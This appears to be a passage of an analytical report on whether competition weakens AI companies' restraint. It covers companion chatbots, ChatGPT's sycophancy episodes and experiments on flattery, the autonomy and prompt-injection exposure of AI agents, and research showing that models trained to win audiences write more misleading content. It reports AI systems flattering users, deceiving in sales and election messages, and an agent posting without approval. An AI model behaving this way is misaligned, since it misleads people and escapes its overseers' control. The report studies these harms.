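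Competition is not needed to explain Luka's reversal, because angry subscribers can cancel and ask for refunds even if they have no other app to switch to. Rivals may still have made Luka more worried about cancellations. The original feature probably did not harm the adults who used it, but its sudden removal clearly distressed them. Luka could have avoided much of that distress by applying the change only to new users from the start, which is roughly the policy it later adopted.

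Luka had an incentive to reverse its restriction because it had lost paying customers, and restoring the feature for adults carried only a modest legal risk. Character.AI had an incentive to keep its restriction because the affected users paid little, and reversing it could have brought new lawsuits.

### Companion features at larger companies

Larger companies were adding companion features before Character.AI restricted its own. In July 2025 Elon Musk's xAI gave its Grok chatbot a flirtatious anime character called Ani. Musk justified the feature by predicting that AI companions would raise the birth rate. The launch came three months before Character.AI announced its restrictions, so xAI was not responding to demand from teenagers whom Character.AI had turned away.

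OpenAI's position changed more visibly. When asked in August 2025 for a decision that had been good for the world but bad for winning, chief executive Sam Altman mentioned that OpenAI had not put a "sex bot avatar" in ChatGPT. In October he announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He said OpenAI had improved its handling of mental-health problems and wanted to treat adults like adults. OpenAI missed the December date, saying it first wanted to get better at predicting users' ages.

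This looks like erosion, since only two months earlier Altman had described leaving out a similar feature as restraint. But written erotica differs from an avatar that simulates a girlfriend, and Altman did not mention losing users to xAI or any other rival. Even a company with no rivals might have decided that its rules for adults were too strict.

Meta offers the clearest sign of competitive pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg had pushed staff to loosen the limits on Meta's AI characters, including those on romantic roleplay. Employees said he complained of having missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and did not want to miss out again. Meta denied that he had resisted safeguards. If the employees were right, fear of a future rival was enough to weaken Meta's restraint before it had lost any users to one.

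In January 2026, Meta said it would pause teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls. By then the US Federal Trade Commission was examining how chatbots from Character.AI, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Alphabet affected children. A company that restricted its chatbots could therefore expect its main rivals to face similar pressure, though small developers, such as the maker of Seewa.AI, attracted far less attention. According to *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026), China went further in July 2026 with a rule that made ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent withdraw their companion apps.

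## AI assistants and the demand for flattery

General AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini help people write, study, plan and make decisions. Unlike companion apps, they don't depend on a fictional character, but they can still please users in ways that harm them. One way is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter users, agree with them or supply arguments for what they already think. Praise for a bad business plan is more pleasant to read than a list of its flaws, so a company that makes its assistant more critical may lose users to a competitor that doesn't.

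OpenAI twice had to decide in 2025 how much ChatGPT should flatter its users. In April it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. In August it replaced ChatGPT's model with a less flattering one, and users protested until it brought the old one back.

### How training on approval produces flattery

After a language model has learned to produce text, its developer trains it further to give better answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes part of this training. The model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

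Suppose someone asks whether they were right to skip a friend's wedding over a minor quarrel. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for two possible replies.

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 8 | 5 |
| User approval | 5 | 9 |
| Total if quality counts for 80% | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Total if quality counts for 50% | 6.5 | 7.0 |

The flattering reply scores higher when quality counts for less than about 57% of the total score. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants flattery. Users usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down just after reading a reply, before they know how the advice will turn out, so the rating reflects how the advice felt.

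OpenAI can also end up with a more flattering model when it chooses which version to release. Like the social platforms, it gives new versions to a small group of users and compares the results. If it favours the version that people return to most, and people return more often to a model that flatters them, it will tend to pick the more flattering one.

### The April 2025 update

In early 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how OpenAI updated the model that April. In tests, users preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it each day. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users too much.

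OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the launch on 25 April. Users soon complained. When one asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had probably weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. The company had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy, and it gave the favourable user data more weight than its testers' doubts. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

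It is unclear whether most users disliked HH. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while the test results came from a sample of ordinary users. Public embarrassment may therefore have led OpenAI to withdraw a version that many people would have happily kept using.

The withdrawal was also limited. OpenAI went back to its March version, although Sam Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company wanted to keep that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

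OpenAI did not mention a rival in either of its explanations. A company without competitors would have had the same reason to release HH if it judged its product by how often people came back. Competition may have made that measure more important, since OpenAI was under pressure from investors and competing with Google. But competition did not prevent companies from testing for sycophancy. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had developed a test for it in 2022.

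The possible harm was more serious than irritating praise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't account for most of these cases. Case reports also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people out of 800 million, but the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused their symptoms.

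### The removal and return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and more willing to challenge delusions. The company removed the old model from the app without a transition period, as Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*. Some users said they had relied on GPT-4o for creative work, roleplay and emotional nuance. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quoted a Reddit user who said it had helped them through anxiety and depression.

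Altman gave way the next day and promised to restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) linked the reversal to lost subscriptions, but it is unclear how many people cancelled or whether they moved to a rival.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o partly out of restraint and partly to spare users a confusing menu of models. When it reversed the decision, it kept GPT-5 as the default and did not let people on the free plan go back to GPT-4o. Like Replika, OpenAI restored what it had removed for the customers whose cancellations would cost it most.

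Users' complaints in April pushed OpenAI towards a more careful product, but the August protest shows that users can also push a company towards a less careful one. Neither episode required competition from a rival, and nor did Replika's reversal.

In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He said the new, safer version was not connecting with users. An attached memo gave the goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

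When Altman announced the plan for erotica the same month, he also promised a friendlier ChatGPT. Users could now choose a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly". Turley's message shows that managers saw a safer design as a weakness in a competitive market, which is how competitive erosion would begin. It does not show that OpenAI went on to make its models more sycophantic, and Altman attributed the friendlier tone to progress on mental-health problems.

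In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models. Users protested again, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI was determined to go ahead. By the company's count, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day.

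That figure understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because only paying users had access. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. Even so, OpenAI had much less to lose than in August. It also faced wrongful-death lawsuits, which made the old model riskier to keep.

OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* lists GPT-4o as retired from ChatGPT but still available through the company's API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own apps. Users who missed GPT-4o could therefore look for it in those apps. OpenAI would still earn money from their use but would have less control over how the apps presented the model.

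### When an assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel

The protests came from people who were especially attached to one model, but experiments can test whether ordinary users prefer flattery too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first measured how common flattery was. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writers to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

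They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Half spoke to a version that defended their behaviour and half to a version that criticised it. Everyone then answered questions, mostly on a scale of 1 to 7.

| Effect of the flattering version compared with the critical one | Change in average rating |
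|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 points (10%) |
| Quality of the replies | +0.46 points (9%) |
| Likelihood of using the AI for similar questions | +0.61 points (13%) |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

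Telling people that a reply came from an AI did not make them less susceptible to flattery, though they trusted it less than the same reply attributed to a human. Many called the flattering AI "objective" or "fair". These people resemble the naive users in Banchio and colleagues' model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

### When an assistant helps with a decision

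Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited 1,510 US adults and gave each 10 of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money, whether to support a policy, or how much of $3 to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made the decision either on their own or after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary AI or a more sycophantic one.

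The ordinary AI was already sycophantic. On average, 62% of its arguments supported the participant's initial leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% expected AI advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

The ordinary AI instead brought the two groups' choices closer together. The gap between them was 1.03 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's choices usually vary) without a chat and about 0.81 after one. Participants also made smaller errors in tasks with a correct answer. An assistant can favour the user's view and still mention a fact or objection that the user had missed.

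The extra sycophancy removed almost all of this benefit, leaving the gap at about 1.00. The experiment did not include an AI less sycophantic than the ordinary one, but judging by the trend, such an AI might have helped more. If so, companies would be withholding a benefit from users, even though their current products do no harm on average in these tasks.

Users rated the more sycophantic AI 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on a five-point scale. Overall, 65% of users wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, but users of the more sycophantic AI were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want this. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance, but they give a company no reason to add flattery.

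Conlon and Schwardmann also sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but about three-quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary AI in the experiment. Since 2024 the share of supporting arguments has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, a decline too small to distinguish from no change.

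If rivals were pushing one another towards more and more flattery, the share should have risen during those years. But the flat trend is weaker evidence against competitive erosion than it seems, because competing companies can adopt a harmful feature and then keep it, as both do in the autoplay game. Assistants may likewise have settled at the level of flattery that users like. The first few models in the comparison were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, which fits this explanation. However, companies also train their models in similar ways, which could produce similar levels of flattery without competition.

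The comparison is limited as a survey of real products because it used only each model's first reply, and nearly all the replies came through developer APIs instead of the companies' own apps. An app can add a personality setting or remember earlier conversations, and OpenAI has said that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

### Three weeks with a flattering assistant

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Over three weeks, those with an AI had 12 conversations with it about personal matters, many involving a questionable choice, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

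People with the flattering AI felt more understood from the start than people with the neutral AI, and this feeling grew faster. Their willingness to ask the AI for advice was also closer to their willingness to ask friends and family than it was in the neutral group. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), but they did not spend less time with other people, and their emotional well-being was no different.

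In a separate experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three AIs and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the flattering AI, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random. People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

| | Cheng and colleagues | Ibrahim and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
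|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | Quarrels | Personal problems | Mostly economic decisions |
| Compared a flattering AI with | One that condemned the user's conduct | A neutral one and a challenging one | One already about as sycophantic as most products |
| Preference | Flattering AI, rated 13% higher for future use | Flattering AI, chosen by 54.6% | Less flattering AI, by 1.5 percentage points |

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from what each one compared. According to a 2025 version of the paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, one AI in the live chats was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other was told to treat them as the opposite. People may have liked the first partly because the second was harsh. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version and note that users often took neutral replies as approval.

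Comparing flattery with harsh criticism may also have made flattery look more harmful. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a flattering AI did not make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's view less, than a conversation with a neutral one. Cheng and colleagues asked different questions, so the results do not directly contradict each other. But they suggest that the earlier effect came partly from criticism making people more willing to apologise, not only from flattery making them less willing.

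People still preferred flattery when the alternative was neutral. All three results make sense if people like an assistant that is mostly on their side but don't want more flattery than current products give them. A company would then gain nothing by adding flattery but could lose users by removing it. The danger for restraint would be that no company wants to be the first to make its assistant more neutral, even if none is trying to make its assistant more flattering.

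The topic may matter too. Few people need reassurance about an earnings forecast, but many want it after a quarrel with their partner. In May 2026, Willison quoted an Anthropic study that found sycophancy in 25% of Claude's conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, and described both topics as exceptions. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions, and AI advice affected those about as much as other choices. But sharing $3 with a stranger is less personal than deciding whether to apologise to a friend. To separate the effects of topic and comparison, researchers could repeat Conlon and Schwardmann's preference test with participants' own quarrels.

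Cheng and colleagues studied short conversations, as did Conlon and Schwardmann, so length of use does not explain why their results differ. It could still change how much flattery matters. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did, perhaps because they had learned to discount AI's praise. Yet in the three-week study, people with the flattering AI felt increasingly understood. Both could be true, since people can know that an assistant flatters them and still enjoy it.

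None of these experiments measured whether people would leave one real assistant for another. In the three-week study, about the same number of people dropped out with each type of AI, so flattery did not keep more of them involved. But participants earned a bonus for finishing, which makes this a weak test of customer loyalty.

Averages also hide differences between users. In the choice between three AIs, 45% picked either the neutral or the challenging one, which suggests that a more critical assistant could attract many customers. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Some users found ChatGPT's praise irritating, and some had noticed it by putting the same question to Claude or Gemini and getting more criticism. Competition for users like these can encourage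 restraint. Others, including people dealing with trauma or isolation, sought affirmation and might switch to another app if it were removed.

### Subscriptions, advertisements and growth targets

How a company makes money from an assistant affects what it gains from flattery. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and has 200 conversations, each costing the company 5 cents in computing. The company keeps $10 a month. If 5% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber stays for 20 months and brings in $200 after computing costs.

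Now suppose flattery raises use to 240 conversations and lowers cancellations to 4%. Subscribers stay for 25 months, but the company keeps only $8 a month from each, so it again earns $200 per subscriber. Under a flat subscription, flattery pays only if it keeps people subscribed long enough to cover the cost of their extra use, so the company wants customers who are attached to the product but don't use it too much. GPT-4o's most devoted users might have been expensive to serve, but many were paying customers who threatened to leave.

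Advertising makes extra use profitable in itself. If each conversation brings in 8 cents from advertisements and costs 5 cents, 40 more conversations a month earn the company another $1.20, even if flattery has no effect on how long users stay. The incentive disappears if computing costs more than the advertisements bring in, or if advertisers avoid emotional conversations.

ChatGPT now earns money from both subscriptions and advertisements. ChatAI's *OpenAI Pulls GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and More in Major ChatGPT Model Shift* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced advertisements in February 2026 on its free plan and on Go, its cheapest paid plan. When OpenAI announced them in January, it said that it did not optimise ChatGPT for time spent. Among its main rivals, Google said in January that it had no plans to put advertisements in its Gemini app, and Anthropic promised in February to keep Claude free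 of them. Meta had begun using people's conversations with its assistant to choose the advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram.

Researchers could test whether advertising encourages flattery by sending Conlon and Schwardmann's 60 messages to ChatGPT every month through OpenAI's plans with and without advertisements. If it does, replies on the plans with advertisements should gradually become more sycophantic. The test would miss any effect if OpenAI used the same model and settings for everyone, because advertising could then affect replies on all the plans.

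Growth targets can encourage flattery however a company makes its money. An extra free user may cost OpenAI money now but help it persuade investors that ChatGPT will be profitable later. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and sees return visits as a sign that the product is useful. A company can keep a promise not to maximise time spent while pursuing a target for daily users, since someone who opens ChatGPT for two minutes every day counts as much as someone who stays for two hours.

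People may return to a chatbot for better answers or for more praise, and a count of daily users doesn't distinguish between the two. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, better answers seem to have mattered more. Using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o made people more than 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again, while extra flattery made them slightly less likely to. At least for everyday decisions, a company under pressure to grow would probably gain more by improving its model than by making it more flattering.

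## AI agents that compete for customers

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for a user or company, such as buying, selling, writing or running software. A flattering assistant may talk someone into a bad decision, but an agent can carry it out. Companies therefore limit what their agents may do without asking, and users often find these limits annoying.

Competition can weaken an AI agent's restraint in two ways. A company can loosen the limits on the agent to attract users without changing the underlying AI model. It can also train the model to win customers, which may make the model less honest even if nobody at the company wants that. Looser limits usually appear in a settings menu or a product announcement, but a change in the model may go unnoticed until someone tests for it.

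### An agent with few limits and its safer rivals

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. According to The Daily Upside, it has no AI model of its own and uses models such as Claude and ChatGPT to answer messages, manage calendars or buy groceries. To do these tasks, it needs access to the user's messages and credit cards. Tech Brew's *The race to create the new, safer OpenClaw* reports that it came with no guardrails by default.

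According to catalaize's *OpenClaw*, the OpenClaw agent had more than 145,000 stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by February 2026. Security researchers had found that it stored login details as plain text and was vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions for the agent in a web page or message. A star works much like a bookmark, so the count measures interest in OpenClaw, not how many people left a more careful product for it. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that the January launch of Anthropic's agent, Claude Cowork, drew more users to OpenClaw. That looks more like a growing market than business stealing.

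Larger companies copied much of what OpenClaw could do but advertised more control. Nvidia released software meant to make OpenClaw more secure, and Perplexity promoted its own agent as a safer alternative. Anthropic let people start Cowork tasks from their phones and then let Claude operate a Mac's mouse and keyboard. The companies competed on safety, but these agents had more access to users' computers than their earlier products did, so restraint fell in that respect.

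Companies that sell AI agents have reason to compete on safety when the customer suffers the damage. At Meta, an in-house agent posted advice on an internal forum without approval, and an employee who followed it exposed sensitive data to other staff. At Amazon's cloud business, someone gave an agent the wrong permissions, and the agent caused a 13-hour outage. A business that knows of such incidents has good reason to pay for a more careful agent, much as Dewatripont and Tirole predict for features that repel customers. It has less reason to pay for protections that benefit only outsiders, such as people who receive its agent's emails.

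Few ordinary consumers had switched to any AI agent by March 2026. Tech Brew put the peak audience of Perplexity's browser agent at 2.8 million people a week. It said that the audience of ChatGPT's agent had reportedly fallen below 1 million, compared with 900 million for ChatGPT as a whole.

### When people approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, used to ask for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) described this default as "purposefully conservative" and acknowledged that some developers bypassed it. In March 2026 the company introduced auto mode, in which a separate automated check reviews each action and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. In August it made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

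Requiring Claude Code to ask for approval may not have protected people much, so letting it do most things without asking may be a smaller loss of restraint than it looks. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks switched off.

Anthropic also paid for an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers were each asked, partway through a coding session, to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also became less careful with practice, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

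If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and a quarter of sessions have no checks, people would stop only about 10% of dangerous commands overall. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also benefits when its agent can work longer without interruption. But auto mode would still do much better than people if its true success rate were half what the experiment found.

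The change does less for people who had already turned the checks off, because Anthropic did not override defaults that users had set, though it may prompt them once to switch. Someone who read every request carefully could be slightly worse off under the new default, since auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

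OpenAI had added a similar option to Codex, its coding agent, in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, presented it as an alternative to frequent approval requests and unrestricted access. But in September, a month after Anthropic changed its default, OpenAI still recommended starting with the mode that asks for approval, and users had to turn on the looser modes in the settings. OpenAI's approval mode was less strict than Claude Code's old default, though, because it let the agent edit files in the current project and run routine commands without asking.

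Developers stayed with Claude Code and either clicked "yes" to the approval requests or turned them off. Nothing in these figures suggests that developers left for Codex because of the requests. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, adopted auto mode because the constant requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. This is a poor example of competition eroding restraint, because Anthropic would have faced that problem without any rivals, and it replaced the old limit with one that seems to work better.

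The announcement also shows a company using safety to compete. Anthropic commissioned a July test of 72 prompt-injection attacks, each tried ten times. None succeeded against its three newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with automatic review. Most of that gap came from the models rather than auto mode, since attacks on the Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without it. OpenAI updated its automatic review shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the comparison may already have been out of date.

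### Letting an agent spend money

OpenAI also limited what ChatGPT's browsing agent could do. According to AARP, the agent asks for permission before making a purchase or sending an email, and OpenAI trained it to refuse bank transfers. A competitor could offer faster shopping by letting its agent buy without asking.

So far, shoppers have shown little demand for buying through AI assistants. OpenAI's Instant Checkout let people buy from some shops without leaving ChatGPT, but Tech Brew reports that Walmart's conversion rate there (the share of visits that end in a purchase) was about a third of the rate on its own website. In March, Scott (2026) reported in *ChatGPT shopping experience overhauled after Instant Checkout failure* that OpenAI was moving away from the feature. In a survey the same month, Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* found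 that regular users of AI answer tools used them least for buying things.

Google, by contrast, was expanding purchases in its chatbot, Gemini. The clothing company Gap announced that people could buy its products directly in Gemini, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments* found that Gemini was the only chatbot with working purchases built in. Fear of losing shoppers would have led OpenAI to keep its own feature, but OpenAI dropped it. It did so because of poor results, not to protect users, and selling inside a chat is different from letting an agent buy without asking. The pressure to stop asking users to confirm purchases could return if automated shopping becomes popular.

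A spending limit is another possible safeguard. PYMNTS describes a law firm's warning that companies will need to know whether an agent may make a given purchase, at what price and how often. Frequency matters because an agent that can spend up to $20 at a time without asking could spend $1,000 in a day by making 50 purchases. A company could therefore keep its advertised $20 limit while quietly allowing more purchases. There is little public evidence on whether companies have loosened such limits to attract users.

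### Training a model to win customers

Even if a company keeps all these limits, training can change how its agent behaves within them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether models that learn to win over an audience also become less honest. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign messages from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

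For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini with different life stories, said what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models in two ways:

- **Rejection fine-tuning** trains the model on the message that most of the audience preferred, together with the reasoning that produced it, and discards the other message.
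- **Text feedback** does the same but also trains the model to predict each person's comments, which can reveal the parts of a message that worked.

El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its original version on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

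| Task and model | Win rate against original | False or misleading messages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False or misleading content increased in five of the six cases, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, Qwen or Llama described a watch case as soft silicone when the product description did not mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, the stated death toll rose from 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign messages also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

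El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures come from different models. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement and a 188.6% rise in disinformation, come from the same model and training method. Percentage increases can also make rare problems sound common. The 14.0% rise, for example, means about three more misleading pitches per 1,000.

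Misleading pitches explain less than half of Llama's gain in sales. Even if every one of them had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for at most 2.6 of its 5.9 extra percentage points. The rest must have come from better writing, or from exaggeration that the automated check missed. A company could therefore remove the misleading pitches and probably keep much of the benefit. On social media, false posts could explain more of Qwen's gain, up to 4.8 of its 7.5 extra points.

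The harms also depended on who was judging. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar characteristics instead of life stories. Training again made the models more persuasive and increased misleading sales pitches and populism. But on average, election disinformation did not increase, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

### What the simulated shoppers could not do

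The simulated shoppers chose from the text alone and never received the product, so they could not return it, write a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can check claims and punish made-up ones, which might reduce the problem. In their one test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This shows that the model had become more persuasive to people too, but not that buyers would have stayed happy after the product arrived.

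Reputation could easily outweigh a gain of this size. Suppose an honest pitch persuades 50 out of 100 shoppers and a misleading one persuades 56. Each sale earns $10, and a satisfied customer later brings in another $20. The honest seller earns $1,500. The misleading seller earns more only if fewer than about 16% of its customers leave over the false claim. But a seller that expects no repeat business earns $560 by misleading customers and $500 by being honest, so reputation gives it no reason to tell the truth.

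The experiment also tests training on approval better than it tests competition between companies. Each model competed with its own earlier version, and no company lost customers to another. A monopolist that trained its model on sales could get the same result, just as OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings could produce flattery even if OpenAI had no rivals. Competition would matter if it made companies train more heavily on sales or check less carefully for false claims, but El and Zou did not test whether it has either effect.

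Both models are also far smaller than the leading ones. A more capable model might find honest ways to persuade people, or might mislead them in ways that are harder to detect.

### How open-weight models add deployers

El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, which rejected the job because it involved election content. They found no comparable barrier to training for sales or social media engagement. OpenAI can enforce such a rule because the model runs on the company's own systems. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer can't supervise every later use this way.

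This makes it much cheaper to offer an unrestrained product. Suppose 20,000 people want an agent that never asks before acting, and each would bring in $50 a year after running costs. That $1 million a year is far too little to justify spending $100 million on training a new model, but it would be enough for a company that could adapt an existing model for $200,000. As more companies become able to enter the market, the chance that at least one will abandon restraint rises, as in the earlier example with 20 companies.

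Some developers have already moved to open models, mainly to save money. In *OpenClaw’s ChatGPT moment sparks concern that AI models are becoming commodities* (2026), the consultant David Hendrickson said that people running OpenClaw were choosing Chinese models because they were good enough and cheaper than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These users switched to competitors' models, but not necessarily to less restrained ones.

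Open models make careful products cheaper too. Nvidia's *Nemotron Labs* points out that a company can inspect and modify every layer of an open agent, and can keep patient records or financial data on its own computers. Nvidia profits from this because it sells the chips for these computers, but the privacy benefit is real. Low costs help any small group of customers get what it wants, whether that is more or less protection.

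### How rivalry between biased advisers can help users

El and Zou's shoppers could not tell which seller was honest. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, study users who can work out how well each AI system serves them. They prove that competition can then give a user nearly the same result as a perfectly loyal adviser, even if every available AI system is biased.

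The proof requires some weighted average of the providers' interests, with no negative weights, to be close to the user's own. In mathematical terms, the user's interests must lie in or near the convex hull of the providers' interests. No individual provider has to be trustworthy, as long as the providers' biases differ in ways that can cancel out.

Collina and colleagues illustrate this with a doctor who uses AI systems sponsored by drug companies. In a simple version with invented numbers, half of the patients need drug A and half need drug B, but the doctor can't tell which one a patient needs. Each drug's maker offers an assistant that can. Each company values the patient's recovery at 10, its own sale at 8 and its rival's sale at −8.

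| Prescription | Doctor | Maker of A | Maker of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, correctly | 10 | 18 | 2 |
| Drug A, wrongly | 0 | 8 | −8 |
| Drug B, correctly | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Drug B, wrongly | 0 | −8 | 8 |

If only the maker of drug A offers an assistant, the maker does best by having it recommend A to everyone. The doctor then averages 5, no better than guessing, and the maker of drug B averages −3.

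Now suppose the maker of B offers an honest assistant. The doctor finds that the new one is more accurate and switches to it. The maker of B now averages 10. It might do better with an assistant that is only slightly more accurate than its rival's and still favours drug B, but the maker of A could then win the doctor back by making its own assistant slightly more accurate than that.

This can stop only when the doctor gets honest advice. The companies' biases cancel out, so their payoffs always add up to twice the doctor's. If the doctor averages less than 10, at least one company must also average less than 10, and that company could get 10 by offering an honest assistant. The doctor therefore ends up with the full 10, although each company would have given biased advice if it had no competitor.

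Real interests rarely cancel out so exactly. Collina and colleagues measure everyone's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and let ε (epsilon) stand for the largest gap between the user's interests and the best weighted average of the providers'. The user then loses at most 2ε compared with having a perfectly loyal adviser. If ε is 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1, but if ε is 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing because no loss on this scale can be larger.

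To test whether such averages exist, Collina and colleagues gave one AI model 100 differently worded instructions for rating films. The best weighted average of these ratings was closer to human ratings than any single version, with an error about 71% smaller. A simple average did worse than the best single version, so the weights mattered. In separate simulations of competing advisers, adding a second provider usually helped the user considerably. These tests support the mathematics, but they don't show that real AI companies' biases cancel out.

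### When providers share a bias or users cannot compare

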